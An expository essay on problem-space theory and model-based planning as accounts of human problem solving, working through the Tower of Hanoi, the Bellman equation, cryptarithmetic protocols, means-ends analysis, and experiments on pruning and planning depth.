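# Problem-space theory and model-based planning as accounts of human goal-directed behaviour

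## What are a problem space and a Markov decision process?

Problem-space theory, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon set out between 1958 and 1972, is an account of how people solve unfamiliar problems. According to the theory, a person represents a problem internally as a space of possible situations and selectively searches that space for one that counts as a solution. Model-based planning is a later, more mathematical account of much the same behaviour. It is based on the Markov decision process (MDP), a formal description of problems in which each choice affects later ones. Psychologists and neuroscientists now use MDPs to model how people and animals pursue goals.

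The two accounts look alike, and researchers often treat the second as a restatement of the first. For example, *Representational efficiency outweighs action efficiency in human program induction* (Sanborn, Bourgin and colleagues, 2018) introduces the theory of MDPs as a framework for modelling problem solving as search within a problem space. The translation mostly works, but it adds assumptions that Newell and Simon did not make. These assumptions are easiest to see in a problem small enough to write out in full.

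### The Tower of Hanoi as a problem space

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a set of discs of different sizes. In the three-disc version, all the discs start on peg A, with the largest at the bottom, and the solver has to get them all onto peg C. The solver may move only one disc at a time, always from the top of a stack and never onto a smaller disc.

Anderson, in *Problem Solving and Learning*, gives the standard vocabulary. A *state* is a situation that the problem can be in, here an arrangement of discs on pegs. Three letters are enough to name one, for the pegs that hold the small, the medium and the large disc, so the puzzle starts in AAA. Each disc can be on any of three pegs, and discs that share a peg can lie in only one order, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states. An *operator* is a real or imagined action that turns one state into another. The *goal* is the state that the solver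 wants to reach, CCC. A *path* is a sequence of operators together with the states along the way, and a path that ends at the goal is a solution. The shortest solution takes seven moves, and there is only one of that length:

AAA → CAA → CBA → BBA → BBC → ABC → ACC → CCC

A *problem space* is the solver's own representation of the task. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, divides it into the mental representation of the problem, the goal, and the set of actions that the solver will consider. The actions need not be physically possible, since a person can imagine lifting the large disc from under the others to see what would follow. Ohlsson also complains that many researchers now use "problem space" loosely to mean little more than "context".

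The technical sense is worth keeping because Simon and Newell's *Human Problem Solving* distinguishes a problem space from a *task environment*. The task environment is the problem as an outside observer with full knowledge would describe it, and it includes the 27 arrangements. A problem space belongs to a particular person, and each of its states is a state of knowledge, meaning what the person knows about the problem at that moment and can recall in a fraction of a second. Suppose someone looking at the untouched tower realises that the two smaller discs must sit on B before the large one can go to C. That person is now in a new state, even though no disc has moved. Search ends when the state of knowledge includes the answer.

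The solver also does not have to hold the whole space in mind. Anderson points out that Newell and Simon thought people represent states and operators and generate paths from them as they go, either by acting or by imagining the actions. The sequences that start from the present state form a *decision tree*, which grows quickly with depth. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues note in their 2026 review, *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, that K options at each of N steps give K to the power N sequences. The Tower of Hanoi never has more than three legal moves at a time, so seven moves give at most 3⁷ = 2,187 sequences, only one of which solves the puzzle. People therefore need *heuristics*, rules that shorten the search by ignoring some possibilities or by estimating their worth with little computation.

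### The same puzzle as a Markov decision process

An MDP has four ingredients: states, actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the present state and the action) and rewards, which are numbers the decision maker collects along the way. The next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, which is called the Markov property. The Tower of Hanoi has this property because the legal moves depend only on where the discs are now. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on learning from reward, Sutton and Barto advise treating the property as a requirement on how the state is described. The description must include everything about the past that matters for the future.

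A Markov decision process uses rewards to specify the goal. For a maze, researchers often set a reward of −1 for every time step before escape, so that collecting the most reward means getting out fastest. The same approach works for the puzzle if each move earns −1 and the episode ends at CCC.

A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take each one. The *value* of a state under a given policy is the total future reward that the decision maker can expect from there. A solver who picks at random among the legal moves needs about 142 moves on average to get from AAA to CCC, so the start state is worth about −142 under that policy, compared with −7 under the best policy.

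The values under the best policy satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′, r | s, a) · [ r + γ · V(s′) ]

Here s is the present state, V(s) is its value under the best policy, a is an action available in s, s′ is a possible next state, and r is the reward received on the way there. The probability of reaching s′ and receiving r after taking action a in state s is p(s′, r | s, a), and Σ means summing over every possible pair of s′ and r. The discount rate γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1, and it can be 1 for a puzzle that is sure to end. "Max over a" means taking the largest of these sums across the available actions. The value of a state is therefore the immediate reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible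 outcomes.

V appears on both sides, so the equation is a system with one equation per state. For the puzzle, one can solve this system by working backwards. Each move has only one possible outcome, so every probability is 1 or 0 and the sum reduces to −1 + V(s′).

The goal ends the episode, so V(CCC) = 0. In ACC only the small disc is out of place, and moving it to C gives −1 + 0 = −1. The other two legal moves lead to non-goal states, which are worth at most −1, so those moves are worth at most −2. Therefore V(ACC) = −1. In ABC the solver can move the medium disc to C and reach ACC, for −1 + (−1) = −2. Moving the small disc to B or C instead leaves the solver three moves from the goal, for −1 + (−3) = −4. So V(ABC) = −2. From BBC the best move is the small disc to A, which gives V(BBC) = −3. Four more steps of the same kind give V(AAA) = −7.

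With −1 per move and no discounting, the value of a state is minus the number of moves still needed. A solver that knows these values needs to look only one move ahead. Moving to the neighbour with the highest value at each step produces the seven-move solution.

### What the translation adds and what it can lose

| | Problem space | Markov decision process |
|---|---|---|
| State | What the solver knows at a given moment | A description of the situation that is enough to predict what comes next |
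| Step | An operator that turns one state into another | An action with a probability for each outcome |
| Aim | Reach a goal state | Collect the most reward on average |
| Solution | A path that ends at the goal | A policy that covers every state |
| Author of the description | The solver | Usually the researcher |

The clearest advantage of a Markov decision process over a problem space is that it includes probabilities. Suppose a solver drops the disc one time in ten and has to try again. The seven-move path is still the best one, but each move now takes 1/0.9 attempts on average, and the start state is worth about −7.8. Graded rewards help with problems that have no single end point. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, use the example of an office robot that delivers mail, fetches coffee and keeps a laboratory tidy. Mail keeps arriving and the laboratory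 gets untidy again, so the robot is judged on how well it does over time and the resources it uses.

The MDP also supplies a standard of optimality, but that standard depends on the rewards, which the researcher chooses. If the Hanoi solver receives +1 for finishing and 0 for every other move, with γ = 1, then every path that eventually reaches CCC is worth exactly 1, whatever its length. Sutton and Barto set an exercise about a robot that is rewarded this way and shows no improvement at escaping from a maze. With γ = 0.9, the shorter path is worth more, since seven moves are worth 0.53 and eight moves 0.48. Classical planning in artificial intelligence, which Boutilier and colleagues treat as a special case of the MDP, usually counted all plans that reach the goal as equally good. An MDP can therefore describe a solver who is indifferent to path length, and a researcher who sets a reward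 of −1 per move is assuming that the solver prefers shorter paths.

Most of the losses come from how researchers use MDPs in practice. A researcher who models the puzzle as an MDP will normally take the 27 arrangements, the task environment, as the states and assume that the person works with the same description. The states then represent the world rather than what the person knows. To solve the Bellman equation exactly, the person would also have to know every transition from every state. Sutton and Barto write that an exact solution requires accurate knowledge of how the environment behaves, enough computing power, and states with the Markov property, and that these assumptions are rarely true in practice. Backgammon meets the first and third requirements, but it has about 10²⁰ states, so a fast computer would need thousands of years to solve the equation for it.

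A partially observable MDP is a standard way to put knowledge back into the model. The decision maker does not see the true state and relies instead on a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states. This handles a robot that cannot tell whether the mail has come, but it does little for the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver can see every disc and knows all the rules. The solver has not worked out the consequences of those facts, and can hold a perfectly accurate belief about the discs and still have no idea what to do next. To capture that, a modeller has to treat the steps of thought themselves as actions. Sutton and Barto allow for this, and some recent models of planning do it, but most people don't mean this when they call a puzzle an MDP.

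Heuristic search also fits within the Markov decision process framework. The searcher expands the right-hand side of the Bellman equation a few steps deep, which produces a partial decision tree, and assigns a rough estimate of value to each tip. This describes much human search reasonably well, but it treats the searcher as falling short of an optimum that Newell and Simon's problem solver never aimed to reach.

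### Planning and learning: a blocked road

*Planning* is choosing an action by using an internal model to work out the consequences of possible actions. For example, a commuter can drive to work by a bridge road, which takes 20 minutes, or a ring road, which takes 30. Each minute counts as −1. One morning the radio reports, for the first time, that the bridge is closed.

A commuter who has learned how the roads connect can change one fact in that model, recalculate the values of both routes and take the ring road the same morning. This is *model-based reinforcement learning*, which means learning how actions change states and using that knowledge to compute values. In *model-free reinforcement learning*, the commuter learns the values of actions directly from past rewards and has no record of which states they lead to. At the first junction, this commuter has stored only two values, −20 for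 the bridge road and −30 for the ring road. The radio news changes neither value, so the commuter still takes the bridge road.

The commuter drives ten minutes to the barrier, ten minutes back and thirty minutes on the ring road, for a total of −50 against an expected −20. The difference of −30 is a *reward prediction error*. In a simple version of model-free learning, the commuter corrects the stored value by a fraction of the error, say a fifth, so the value of the bridge road falls from −20 to −26. A second bad morning lowers it to −30.8, just below the ring road's −30, and on the third morning the commuter takes the ring road.

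Daw's *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search* traces the argument to Edward Tolman, a psychologist who studied rats in mazes. In 1948 Tolman argued that animals must be using a learned map if they find new routes when old ones are blocked. This inference holds only if the blockage is new, because a driver who has met bridge closures before may have learned to turn right when the radio mentions one, without using a map.

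However, a model-free driver needs very little computation to choose, because it only compares two stored numbers, while the model-based driver has to combine many small facts every time.

Daw adds that a model can be used without searching along paths. In the Hanoi puzzle, for example, one can give all 27 states a value of 0 and then repeatedly apply the Bellman equation to all of them at once. After one round, every state one move from the goal has its correct value. After two rounds, every state within two moves does, and after seven rounds, all the values are correct. A network of neurons could in principle do something similar for a small problem, but hardly for chess, which has far too many positions for each to have its own neuron.

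### Two assumptions

Researchers who describe human behaviour as planning usually assume that people search an internal model of their situation and that they search for the best path. Kuperwajs and colleagues build both assumptions into their definition of planning, in which a person simulates the consequences of possible courses of action and then selects the one with the highest expected value. This definition is convenient for modellers, but it makes the second assumption hard to question separately from the first.

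Newell and Simon claimed that people search an internal model without claiming that they find the best path. Their solver searches an internal space and stops when it finds an answer, even if a shorter path exists. Simon called stopping at the first option that is good enough *satisficing*. For example, a commuter who mentally runs through possible routes and takes the first one that gets to the office by nine is searching a model, but may arrive later than necessary.

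Conversely, a model-free commuter who is willing to try both routes will settle on the faster one after enough mornings, provided the roads don't change, without ever consulting a map. Sutton and Barto make the general point that someone who has the correct value of every action can choose optimally without knowing what the actions lead to. An observer who sees only that the commuter always takes the fastest route therefore cannot tell whether the commuter is model-based or model-free.

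## What did Newell and Simon claim, and on what evidence?

The answer to a puzzle does not show how a person reached it, so Newell and Simon asked people to think aloud as they worked. They then wrote computer programs that had to go through the same steps.

### A program as an explanation

In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), Newell, Shaw and Simon proposed that an explanation of behaviour should be a program, made of simple and fully specified steps, that produces the behaviour. Simon and Newell later recalled that many people at the time regarded problem solving as close to magic. A program was a safeguard against this view because it will not run if any step is left unspecified.

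Their example was the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in symbolic logic. They gave it the axioms of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* and then the first 52 theorems of the second chapter, in order. It proved 38 of them, about half of these in under a minute each, and it could use every theorem it had proved in later proofs. Newell and colleagues estimated that an exhaustive search would take hundreds or even thousands of years to find proofs that the Logic Theorist found in minutes. The computer's speed was the same in both cases, so the difference came from heuristics.

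Newell and colleagues also varied what the program had in memory. It proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds when the earlier theorems were available, but failed when it had only the axioms. When they put back a single earlier theorem as a hint, it found a longer proof in fifteen minutes. People also do better after a hint or a helpful sequence of problems, and the researchers took this similarity as a sign that the program worked in a human way.

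The Logic Theorist did better when it had more earlier results to build on, but this is only weak evidence that it worked as people do, because almost any method that builds on earlier results will benefit from having more of them. The program showed that selective search is enough to solve problems that people find hard, but not that people solve them this way. Its designers had not fitted it to any record of human behaviour, and Simon and Newell later called the evidence that people use selective search "slender".

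### A slow searcher with a small memory

By 1971 they had compared programs with people in detail. They summarised the theory that year in an article based on the last chapter of *Human Problem Solving*, the 920-page book that followed in 1972. It consists of four propositions:

1. A few broad features of human thinking are the same for every person and every task.
2. These features are enough to ensure that people represent a task as a problem space and solve it there.
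3. The structure of the task environment determines which problem spaces are possible.
4. The structure of the problem space determines which methods of solution are possible.

The broad features are mostly limits. People carry out one mental process at a time, and each takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds. The inputs and outputs are held in a short-term memory with room for about seven symbols. Long-term memory is practically unlimited, but storing a new symbol there takes five or ten seconds. Simon and Newell took most of these figures from simpler experiments, such as those on rote learning and immediate recall. From recordings of people thinking aloud, they estimated that a solver visits about ten states of knowledge a minute.

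At that speed, a space of a few thousand states is effectively infinite. Even the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which has only 243 arrangements, is very difficult for most adults, although at ten arrangements a minute someone could in principle visit them all in less than half an hour. Simon and Newell concluded that people are able or willing to do very little trial and error.

The list of fixed features is short because people adapt to what they are doing. Someone who adapts well to a task does what it requires, so a record of their behaviour mostly describes the task. The person's limits show only where the task strains them. This makes the theory awkward to test, as the best-known example in the book illustrates.

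### DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT

```
  DONALD
+ GERALD
--------
  ROBERT
```

Each letter stands for a different digit, and D = 5. The solver has to find the digits for the other nine letters. There are 9! = 362,880 ways to assign them, and someone who tested five a minute would need about a month on average. Many people finish in ten minutes or less.

They can do so because the sum itself rules out most assignments. A good heuristic is to work on the most constrained column first, meaning the one where the solver already knows most. Counting columns from the right, the reasoning goes like this:

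| Column | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 5 = 10 | T = 0, carry 1 |
| 5 | O + E, plus any carry, ends in O, so E is 0, or 9 with a carry. T already has 0 | E = 9 |
| 2 and 6 | L + L + 1 is odd, so R is odd. Also 5 + G + 1 = R, so R is at least 7, and E already has 9 | R = 7 |
| 3 | A + A, plus any carry, ends in 9, so there is a carry and A is 4 or 9 | A = 4 |
| 2 | L + L + 1 ends in 7, and column 3 needs a carry | L = 8 |
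| 6 | 5 + G + 1 = 7 | G = 1 |
| 4 | N + 7 = B + 10, and only 2, 3 and 6 remain | N = 6, B = 3 |
| – | One digit is left | O = 2 |

The sum is 526485 + 197485 = 723970. Simon and Newell thought a solver would have to try out orderings only for N, B and O, but those letters can also be worked out from column 4.

The people they studied filled in the letters in roughly this order. Simon and Newell took the shared order as evidence that people work serially and with a small short-term memory. In this order, each digit is certain when the solver finds it, so the solver can write it down and does not have to remember rejected guesses. The shared order does rule out blind guessing, but the arithmetic dictates most of that order. A machine with a huge memory that worked on all the columns at once would also find T early and O late. The puzzle also has only one solution, so it cannot show whether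 people look for the best one.

### From a recording to a program

People's remarks while they worked are more informative than the order of their answers. Waterman and Newell (1971), in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce the instructions for this puzzle and the opening words of Subject 3. Participants were to say whatever came to mind, however trivial or apparently irrelevant, and the experimenter would prompt anyone who fell silent.

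Subject 3 began with the two Ds in the right-hand column, concluded that T is zero and wrote it down. The subject then looked for another T, found none, noticed the D at the far left, and moved on to the two Ls that add up to an R. The subject reasoned that R had to be odd because of the carried 1, then repeated the argument.

Ohlsson describes how Newell and Simon turned such a recording, or *protocol*, into an explanation. The researcher first works out the person's problem space from the words and concepts in the recording. Subject 3's states of knowledge contained items such as "T is 0" and "R is odd". The problem space had four operators: process a column, assign a digit to a letter, list the digits a letter could have, and test whether a digit is allowed.

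Next the researcher translates the recording into a path through that space and draws it as a *problem behaviour graph*. Each box represents a state of knowledge and each line an operator. Time runs from left to right and then down, so a return to an earlier state starts a new row. In Subject 3's graph, processing column 1 leads from "D is 5" to "T is 0, carry 1", and processing column 2 leads from there to "R is odd". The repeated argument about column 2 appears underneath.

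The researcher then looks for rules that would have produced the same choices. One of Subject 3's rules was roughly that if you know a letter's digit, you find a column with that letter in it and process the column. Programmers call such an if–then rule a *production*. The researcher then runs the rules on a computer and compares the result with the recording. Waterman and Newell show a run with four productions. It starts from D = 5, derives T = 0, looks for another T but finds none, then turns to R and derives that R is odd. It does not go back over column 2 as Subject 3 did, and they note that doing so would take more productions.

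Comparing the program with the recording can expose gaps that would probably go unnoticed in a verbal explanation. But the test is weaker than it looks, because the researcher extracts the rules from that same recording, and a program with enough rules could match any recording. Newell and Simon knew this and compared the number of rules they needed with the number of steps those rules covered.

People may also think differently when they have to talk. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling up the think-aloud method* with the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. They asked 640 people to think aloud and gave 60 others no such instruction. On the same problems, the people who thought aloud solved 49% and the others 53%, a difference just short of statistical significance. Thinking aloud added about seven seconds to an average time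 of 118 seconds. The same problems were hard for both groups, so there is little sign that talking changes how people solve them, though they may still leave steps unspoken.

### How the solver chooses the next step

A solver in a problem space has to choose which state to continue from and which operator to apply there. The simplest guide is *hill climbing*, in which the solver measures how close each state is to the goal and always moves to a closer one. This works in a space of any size if every state short of the goal has a closer state one move away. It fails on the Tower of Hanoi if the solver measures progress by the number of discs on peg C. Moving the small disc to C raises the count to one. The solver then cannot raise it further without first taking the small disc off again, which is the third move of the shortest solution.

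*Means-ends analysis* copes better with such detours. Newell, Shaw and Simon built it into the General Problem Solver, a program that they meant to work on any task. The program kept a table that linked each kind of difference between the present state and the goal to operators that could reduce it. In logic, for instance, an "or" where the goal has an "and" would point to the rules that change one into the other. The procedure, in the versions that Ohlsson and VanLehn (1988), in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, describe, is:

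1. Compare the present state with the goal and pick an important difference.
2. Look up the operators that reduce this kind of difference, and choose one.
3. If the operator can be applied, apply it. If something prevents this, make removing the obstacle a subgoal, and treat the subgoal in the same way.
4. Repeat until no difference remains.

For the Tower of Hanoi, the table needs only one entry: if a disc is on the wrong peg, move that disc. The most important difference at the start is that the large disc is not on C. It cannot move because the other two are on top of it, so the first subgoal is to move the medium disc to B. The small disc is blocking the medium one, so the next subgoal is to move the small disc to C.

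The solver can now move the small disc to C and the medium disc to B. The small disc then blocks peg C, so the solver moves it onto the medium disc on B and moves the large disc to C. The medium disc is now the largest one out of place. The solver moves the small disc to A to free it, then moves the medium disc to C and the small disc on top of it.

That is the seven-move solution, and the solver has found it without calculating the value of any state. But at the deepest point, the solver has to remember three goals, one inside another. With five discs it would have to remember five, which is a heavy load for a memory with room for seven symbols.

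VanLehn describes a nine-year-old, Cathy, who seems to have worked this way. She had to get three men, weighing 200, 120 and 80 pounds, across a river in a boat that holds 200 pounds. She sent the two lighter men over and then wanted to send the heaviest, but saw that she could not, "because someone has to sail the boat back". Bringing the boat back became her subgoal, and she had the lightest man do it. The heaviest then crossed, the middle one returned with the boat, and the two lighter men crossed again. VanLehn's simulation by means-ends analysis matches all five crossings.

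Chess players need another kind of search, because they usually can't compare the board with one definite goal position. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that they follow a single line of moves until they reach a position they can judge, return to the position on the board, and follow another line. He called this *progressive deepening* and saw it in every player he studied.

Chess doesn't require players to search by progressive deepening. Simon and Newell describe a more efficient method, which is to keep a list of all the positions reached so far, extend the most promising one by a few moves, add the new positions to the list and choose again. A program called MATER used this method to find checkmates. The method repeatedly compares a line that started well with the alternatives, but the searcher has to remember the whole list, and human short-term memory is too small for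 that. Progressive deepening requires remembering little more than the position to return to. Players' use of it is much better evidence for a limited memory than the order in which people solve the letters in DONALD + GERALD, because the chess players depart from the method that would suit the task best if memory were not a constraint.

### Objections

By 1971, Newell and Simon had tested their account in detail on only three tasks: cryptarithmetic, chess and proofs in logic. Critics complained that all three were highly structured and symbolic. Researchers later applied the method to other tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, river-crossing puzzles and thermodynamics problems, but most of these also have clear rules and recognisable solutions.

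Someone who sets out to draw a pretty picture, in VanLehn's example, may not know what the result should look like until the picture is half done. In a paper on such ill-structured problems, Simon argued that the boundary between them and well-structured ones is vague, and that there was no reason to think artificial intelligence would need new concepts to handle them. His argument concerned what a machine could do, and does not establish whether people draw, compose or make policy by heuristic search. VanLehn found only a few studies of that question.

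The critics also objected that the explanation starts only after the researcher has postulated a problem space, and Simon and Newell admitted that they had little to say about where that space comes from. But they rejected the claim that the real work is over once the space is in place. If it were, a person's second chess problem would be trivial, because they would already have the space from the first.

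Means-ends analysis turned out to be less general than its inventors had hoped. In one puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat for two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries. According to Ohlsson, James Greeno found in 1974 that people solve it in short runs of correct forward moves, without the stack of subgoals that the General Problem Solver builds. The evidence from Cathy comes from only one child, working on a simpler puzzle than this one.

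Subgoals were also rare in the Game of 24, where one might be to make a 3 and an 8, which multiply to 24. Wurgaft and colleagues found subgoals in only 9% of attempts, and 58% of participants never mentioned one. People solved 65% of the problems on which they set one subgoal and 53% of those on which they set none, so setting subgoals may help. However, that difference was weaker or absent when other language models coded the transcripts.

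By 1971, Simon and Newell had already weakened their claim, describing means-ends analysis as a special case of a more general process in which people use whatever information is available in the problem space to guide the search. This change does not resolve Ohlsson's further objection that researchers had to write a new table of differences and operators for each kind of task, and a theory of how people solve unfamiliar problems cannot simply assume that they learned the table beforehand.

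People also differ in how they solve the same problem. Ohlsson gave people a puzzle about the order of six coloured blocks in a stack. Some pictured the whole stack and read off the answer, while others eliminated the possible answers one by one. These are different problem spaces, so an average of the two would not describe how anyone solved the puzzle. Newell and colleagues had written in 1958 that there could be no theory of human problem solving if every person and every task were completely idiosyncratic. People do have things in common, such as tentative steps and limited memory, but these are much more general than the strategies seen in the protocols.

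### Why the method disappeared and the idea survived

Ohlsson, who had trained in the method, thinks researchers gave it up mainly because of this variety. Each analysis showed how one person had solved one problem, and nobody found a good way to combine these findings. He once tried to summarise the strategies for a type of puzzle in a kind of grammar, which could generate strategies that no one had used yet. But he could not say what it showed about problem solving in general, and he never made another.

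Analysing the protocols was also slow. A single one could take 10 to 30 hours, and the book devotes 95 pages to one 20-minute attempt at DONALD + GERALD.

Language models have now greatly reduced this work. For the Game of 24 study, two researchers coded 50 attempts by hand, which took each of them more than eight hours on average. At that rate, one person would have needed 816 hours to code all 4,947 usable attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, coded them in under two hours for $74, though it agreed less with the human coders than they did with each other.

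Across many attempts, participants' sequences of operations overlapped far more than those of a program that chose legal operations at random. Participants solved 20% of the problems that require division, compared with 59% of the rest. Of those who failed, 47% never tried dividing. They knew how to divide, and the rules allowed it, but division was apparently not among the operators they considered. This illustrates how a problem space can be smaller than the task environment. However, the study cannot show that people search, because its coding scheme represents every attempt as a search.

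Newell and Simon had meanwhile looked for generality in the *cognitive architecture*, the mental machinery that carries out strategies. This machinery may be constant even if strategies vary without limit. Newell's architecture, Soar, is a computer system that treats every task as movement through a problem space. When it cannot select an operator, it creates a subgoal to resolve the choice and stores the result as a new production. Anderson's architecture, ACT\*, includes a measure of strength to account for improvement with practice and for variation in what people do. Both architectures address learning, which the 1972 theory had largely left aside.

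Architectures of this kind have been successful, but Ohlsson regards them as a detour for the study of problem solving. Their basic steps last around 50 milliseconds, so researchers testing them turned to tasks that take a few seconds at most and don't require people to work out what to do. The principles also apply as much to reading or remembering as to solving a puzzle.

Ohlsson argues that heuristic search survived all this because it is not really open to refutation. Anyone who faces an unfamiliar problem will make some wrong choices, and must then either try something else or give up. Whoever succeeds must therefore have acted tentatively, judged the outcome and changed course when necessary, which Ohlsson considers the key components of heuristic search.

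This argument establishes less than Newell and Simon claimed. A person can act, judge and change course entirely in the outside world, by moving real discs or driving down real roads, as the model-free commuter does. Newell and Simon's more distinctive claim was that much of the search takes place in the head, before the person acts. De Groot's chess players are better evidence for that claim than any argument from necessity, because a player has to compare lines of play before touching a piece.

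## Which heuristics shorten the search?

A decision tree soon becomes too large to search in the head. Even two options at each of eight steps give 2⁸ = 256 sequences. Ruling out one of the two first moves leaves only 128, but may eliminate the best sequence.

*Pruning* means dropping a branch of the tree without evaluating what lies beyond it. Some pruning is safe. Suppose a chess player has found a move that guarantees a draw, and then notices that another move lets the opponent force a win. The player can ignore the opponent's other replies to that move, because one winning reply makes it worse than the draw. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning, and Deep Blue used it to beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. But Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) point out in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* that safe methods still take a lot of computation and depend on information that people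 rarely have. The heuristics below need less computation, but any of them can discard the best sequence.

### Stopping at a large loss

One rule is to stop considering a sequence of moves as soon as it runs into a large loss. Huys and colleagues tested this with 46 volunteers, who moved between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two keys. From a given box, each key always led to the same next box and brought the same gain or loss. After learning which boxes led where, the volunteers played rounds of two to eight moves and tried to earn as much as possible in each.

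Each move gained 140 or 20 pence, lost 20 pence, or brought a large loss. The large loss was 140 pence for one group of volunteers, 100 for another and 70 for the third. In the 140-pence group, an equally good sequence always avoided the large loss, so pruning cost the volunteers nothing. In the other two groups, the best sequence sometimes included the large loss because a gain of 140 pence came after it, so pruning cost them money.

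The researchers described pruning as a chance of stopping at each step of the mental search. If the search stops, everything further along counts as zero:

value of a move = immediate reward + (1 − g) × value of the best move after it

Here g is the probability of stopping the search. The model uses one value of g for the step after a large loss and another for every other step. A loss of 70 followed by a gain of 140 is worth 70 in total. But if a person stops after a large loss 60% of the time, the sequence seems to be worth −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14, so a route worth 0 looks better.

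A model that searched the whole tree predicted 77% of the volunteers' choices, and the best model with pruning predicted 91%. For 40 of the 46 people, the estimated chance of stopping the search was higher after a large loss than elsewhere. The chance of stopping after a large loss was about the same in all three groups, although pruning reduced rewards in only two of them. Huys and colleagues concluded that pruning is a reflex. They compared it to pigeons that keep pecking at a light that signals food, even when each peck cancels the food.

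People would accept an early loss of 70 in a three-move round, but they tended to avoid the same loss when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move round. The model reproduces this difference with fixed stopping probabilities, because the chances of stopping multiply along a sequence, so the choices are still consistent with pruning being a reflex. However, each volunteer played only 48 rounds with the rewards in place, and people might learn to stop pruning if it kept costing them money.

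### Why different heuristics predict the same moves

Researchers cannot observe pruning directly, so they infer it by fitting models to people's choices. For any setting of its parameters, a model gives each available move a probability, which is higher for moves to which it assigns a higher value. Researchers look for the setting that maximizes the product of the probabilities of the moves the person made. Models with more parameters fit more easily, so comparisons between models penalize each extra parameter.

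The difficulty is that different processes can lead to the same move. Suppose a person can choose between a two-step route and a route with no reward. The table shows how much each of four kinds of planner estimates the two-step route is worth. Each planner takes that route if its estimate is above zero.

| Two-step route | Searches everything | Looks one step ahead | Always stops after a large loss | Searches everything, but counts losses double |
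|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100, then +140 | 40 | −100 | −100 | −60 |
| −20, then +140 | 120 | −20 | 120 | 100 |
| +140, then −100 | 40 | 140 | 40 | −60 |

Three of the four planners refuse the route in the top row, so we learn little about a person's reasons from seeing them refuse it too. The three planners choose differently in the other two rows. A person who refuses the top route but takes the other two behaves like the planner that stops after a large loss.

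Huys and colleagues dealt with this by fitting the rival explanations together in one model. Their volunteers weighted losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but pruning still improved the fit after the model allowed for this. To imitate complete pruning of a gain of 140 that follows a loss of 100, a person would have to treat the loss as 240, which is 2.4 times its actual size and well above the measured weighting.

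### Ignoring improbable outcomes

When actions have uncertain results, the tree also branches on the possible results of each action. *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* (Sass, Gönner and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 57 adults aged 18 to 35 and 50 aged 65 to 75 steered a spaceship around six planets to collect fuel. Each of the 140 rounds had three steps. At each step, participants could move to the next planet, which always worked, or jump to a particular planet further away. In half of the rounds, a jump reached its target 90% of the time and landed on each of the target's two neighbours 5% of the time. In the other half, these figures were 50% and 25%.

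One action has a single outcome and the other has three, so a full evaluation has four branches at each step and 4³ = 64 sequences of outcomes over three steps. A person who assumes that every jump will reach its target has only 2³ = 8 sequences to consider. Sass and colleagues compared models with and without this shortcut and concluded that people prune the less likely landings. People also planned fewer than the three available steps.

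Ignoring unintended landings does little harm to a plan when jumps succeed 90% of the time. At 50%, unintended landings are as common as the intended one, so ignoring them is riskier.

Older adults looked less far ahead than younger adults, chose more erratically and undervalued uncertain rewards more. With reliable jumps, their relative performance was 70%, compared with 86% for the younger group. Both groups took about eight and a half seconds to choose their first action, so the older adults' lower scores don't seem to come from deciding too quickly.

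### Looking only a few steps ahead

A planner can also consider every branch but stop at a fixed depth. In *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources*, Snider, Lee and colleagues (2015) studied this with a grid of disks that scrolled down a touchscreen. Players touched one disk in each row, choosing between the two just above their previous choice, and larger disks earned more points. Suppose the choice is between disks worth 64 and 16. A player who looks one row ahead takes the 64, finds at most 16 in the next row and scores 80. A player who looks two rows ahead sees an 81 above the smaller disk, so takes the 16 first and scores 97.

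The researchers compared people's scores with those of simulated players that searched every path to a depth of d rows and replanned every r steps. Such a search takes about (d + 1) × 2ᵈ / r additions per step. On the fast grid, people scored about as well as a simulated player that looked two rows ahead and replanned at every step (12 additions per step), and about as well as one that looked three rows ahead and replanned every three steps (about 11). People could apparently look further only by replanning less often.

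Snider and colleagues found no sign that players simply aimed for the largest disks or avoided the smallest. Huys and colleagues did find pruning, perhaps because their volunteers had to remember where each of the six boxes' keys led, whereas Snider's players could see the disks. But Snider's study had only six participants, two of whom also wrote the paper. Players took about a second per move, which is too fast to add up dozens of numbers one after another. Snider and colleagues suggest that the visual system handles many locations at once. If so, the players' choices resemble those of an exhaustive search, but the players may not have followed one path after another.

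The estimated depth also depends on the method. It was 5.0 rows on the slow grid and 3.5 on the fast one in one analysis, but 3.3 and 2.8 in another that used only the moves matching exactly one simulated depth. The researchers arranged the disks so that different strategies would produce different paths, but some overlap is unavoidable. For example, a player who plans five rows ahead and takes two steps follows the same path as one who plans five rows ahead, takes one step, and then plans four rows ahead.

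Planning depth need not be fixed either. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, asked people to draw a path through all the gems on a grid within 60 seconds, without crossing any point twice. Always going to the nearest gem solved some grids but led to a dead end on others, where the solver had to plan a route through up to eight gems at once. The researchers analysed 65 people who had each tried at least 80 of the 90 problems, and compared them with eight simulated planners that looked from one to eight gems ahead.

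For each group of problems, the shallowest planner that could solve them matched people best. This suggests that people look further ahead when the problem requires it. However, the comparison used only the number of gems people collected before they first turned back, so it could not distinguish someone who had planned five gems ahead from someone who spotted the dead end from the shape of the grid.

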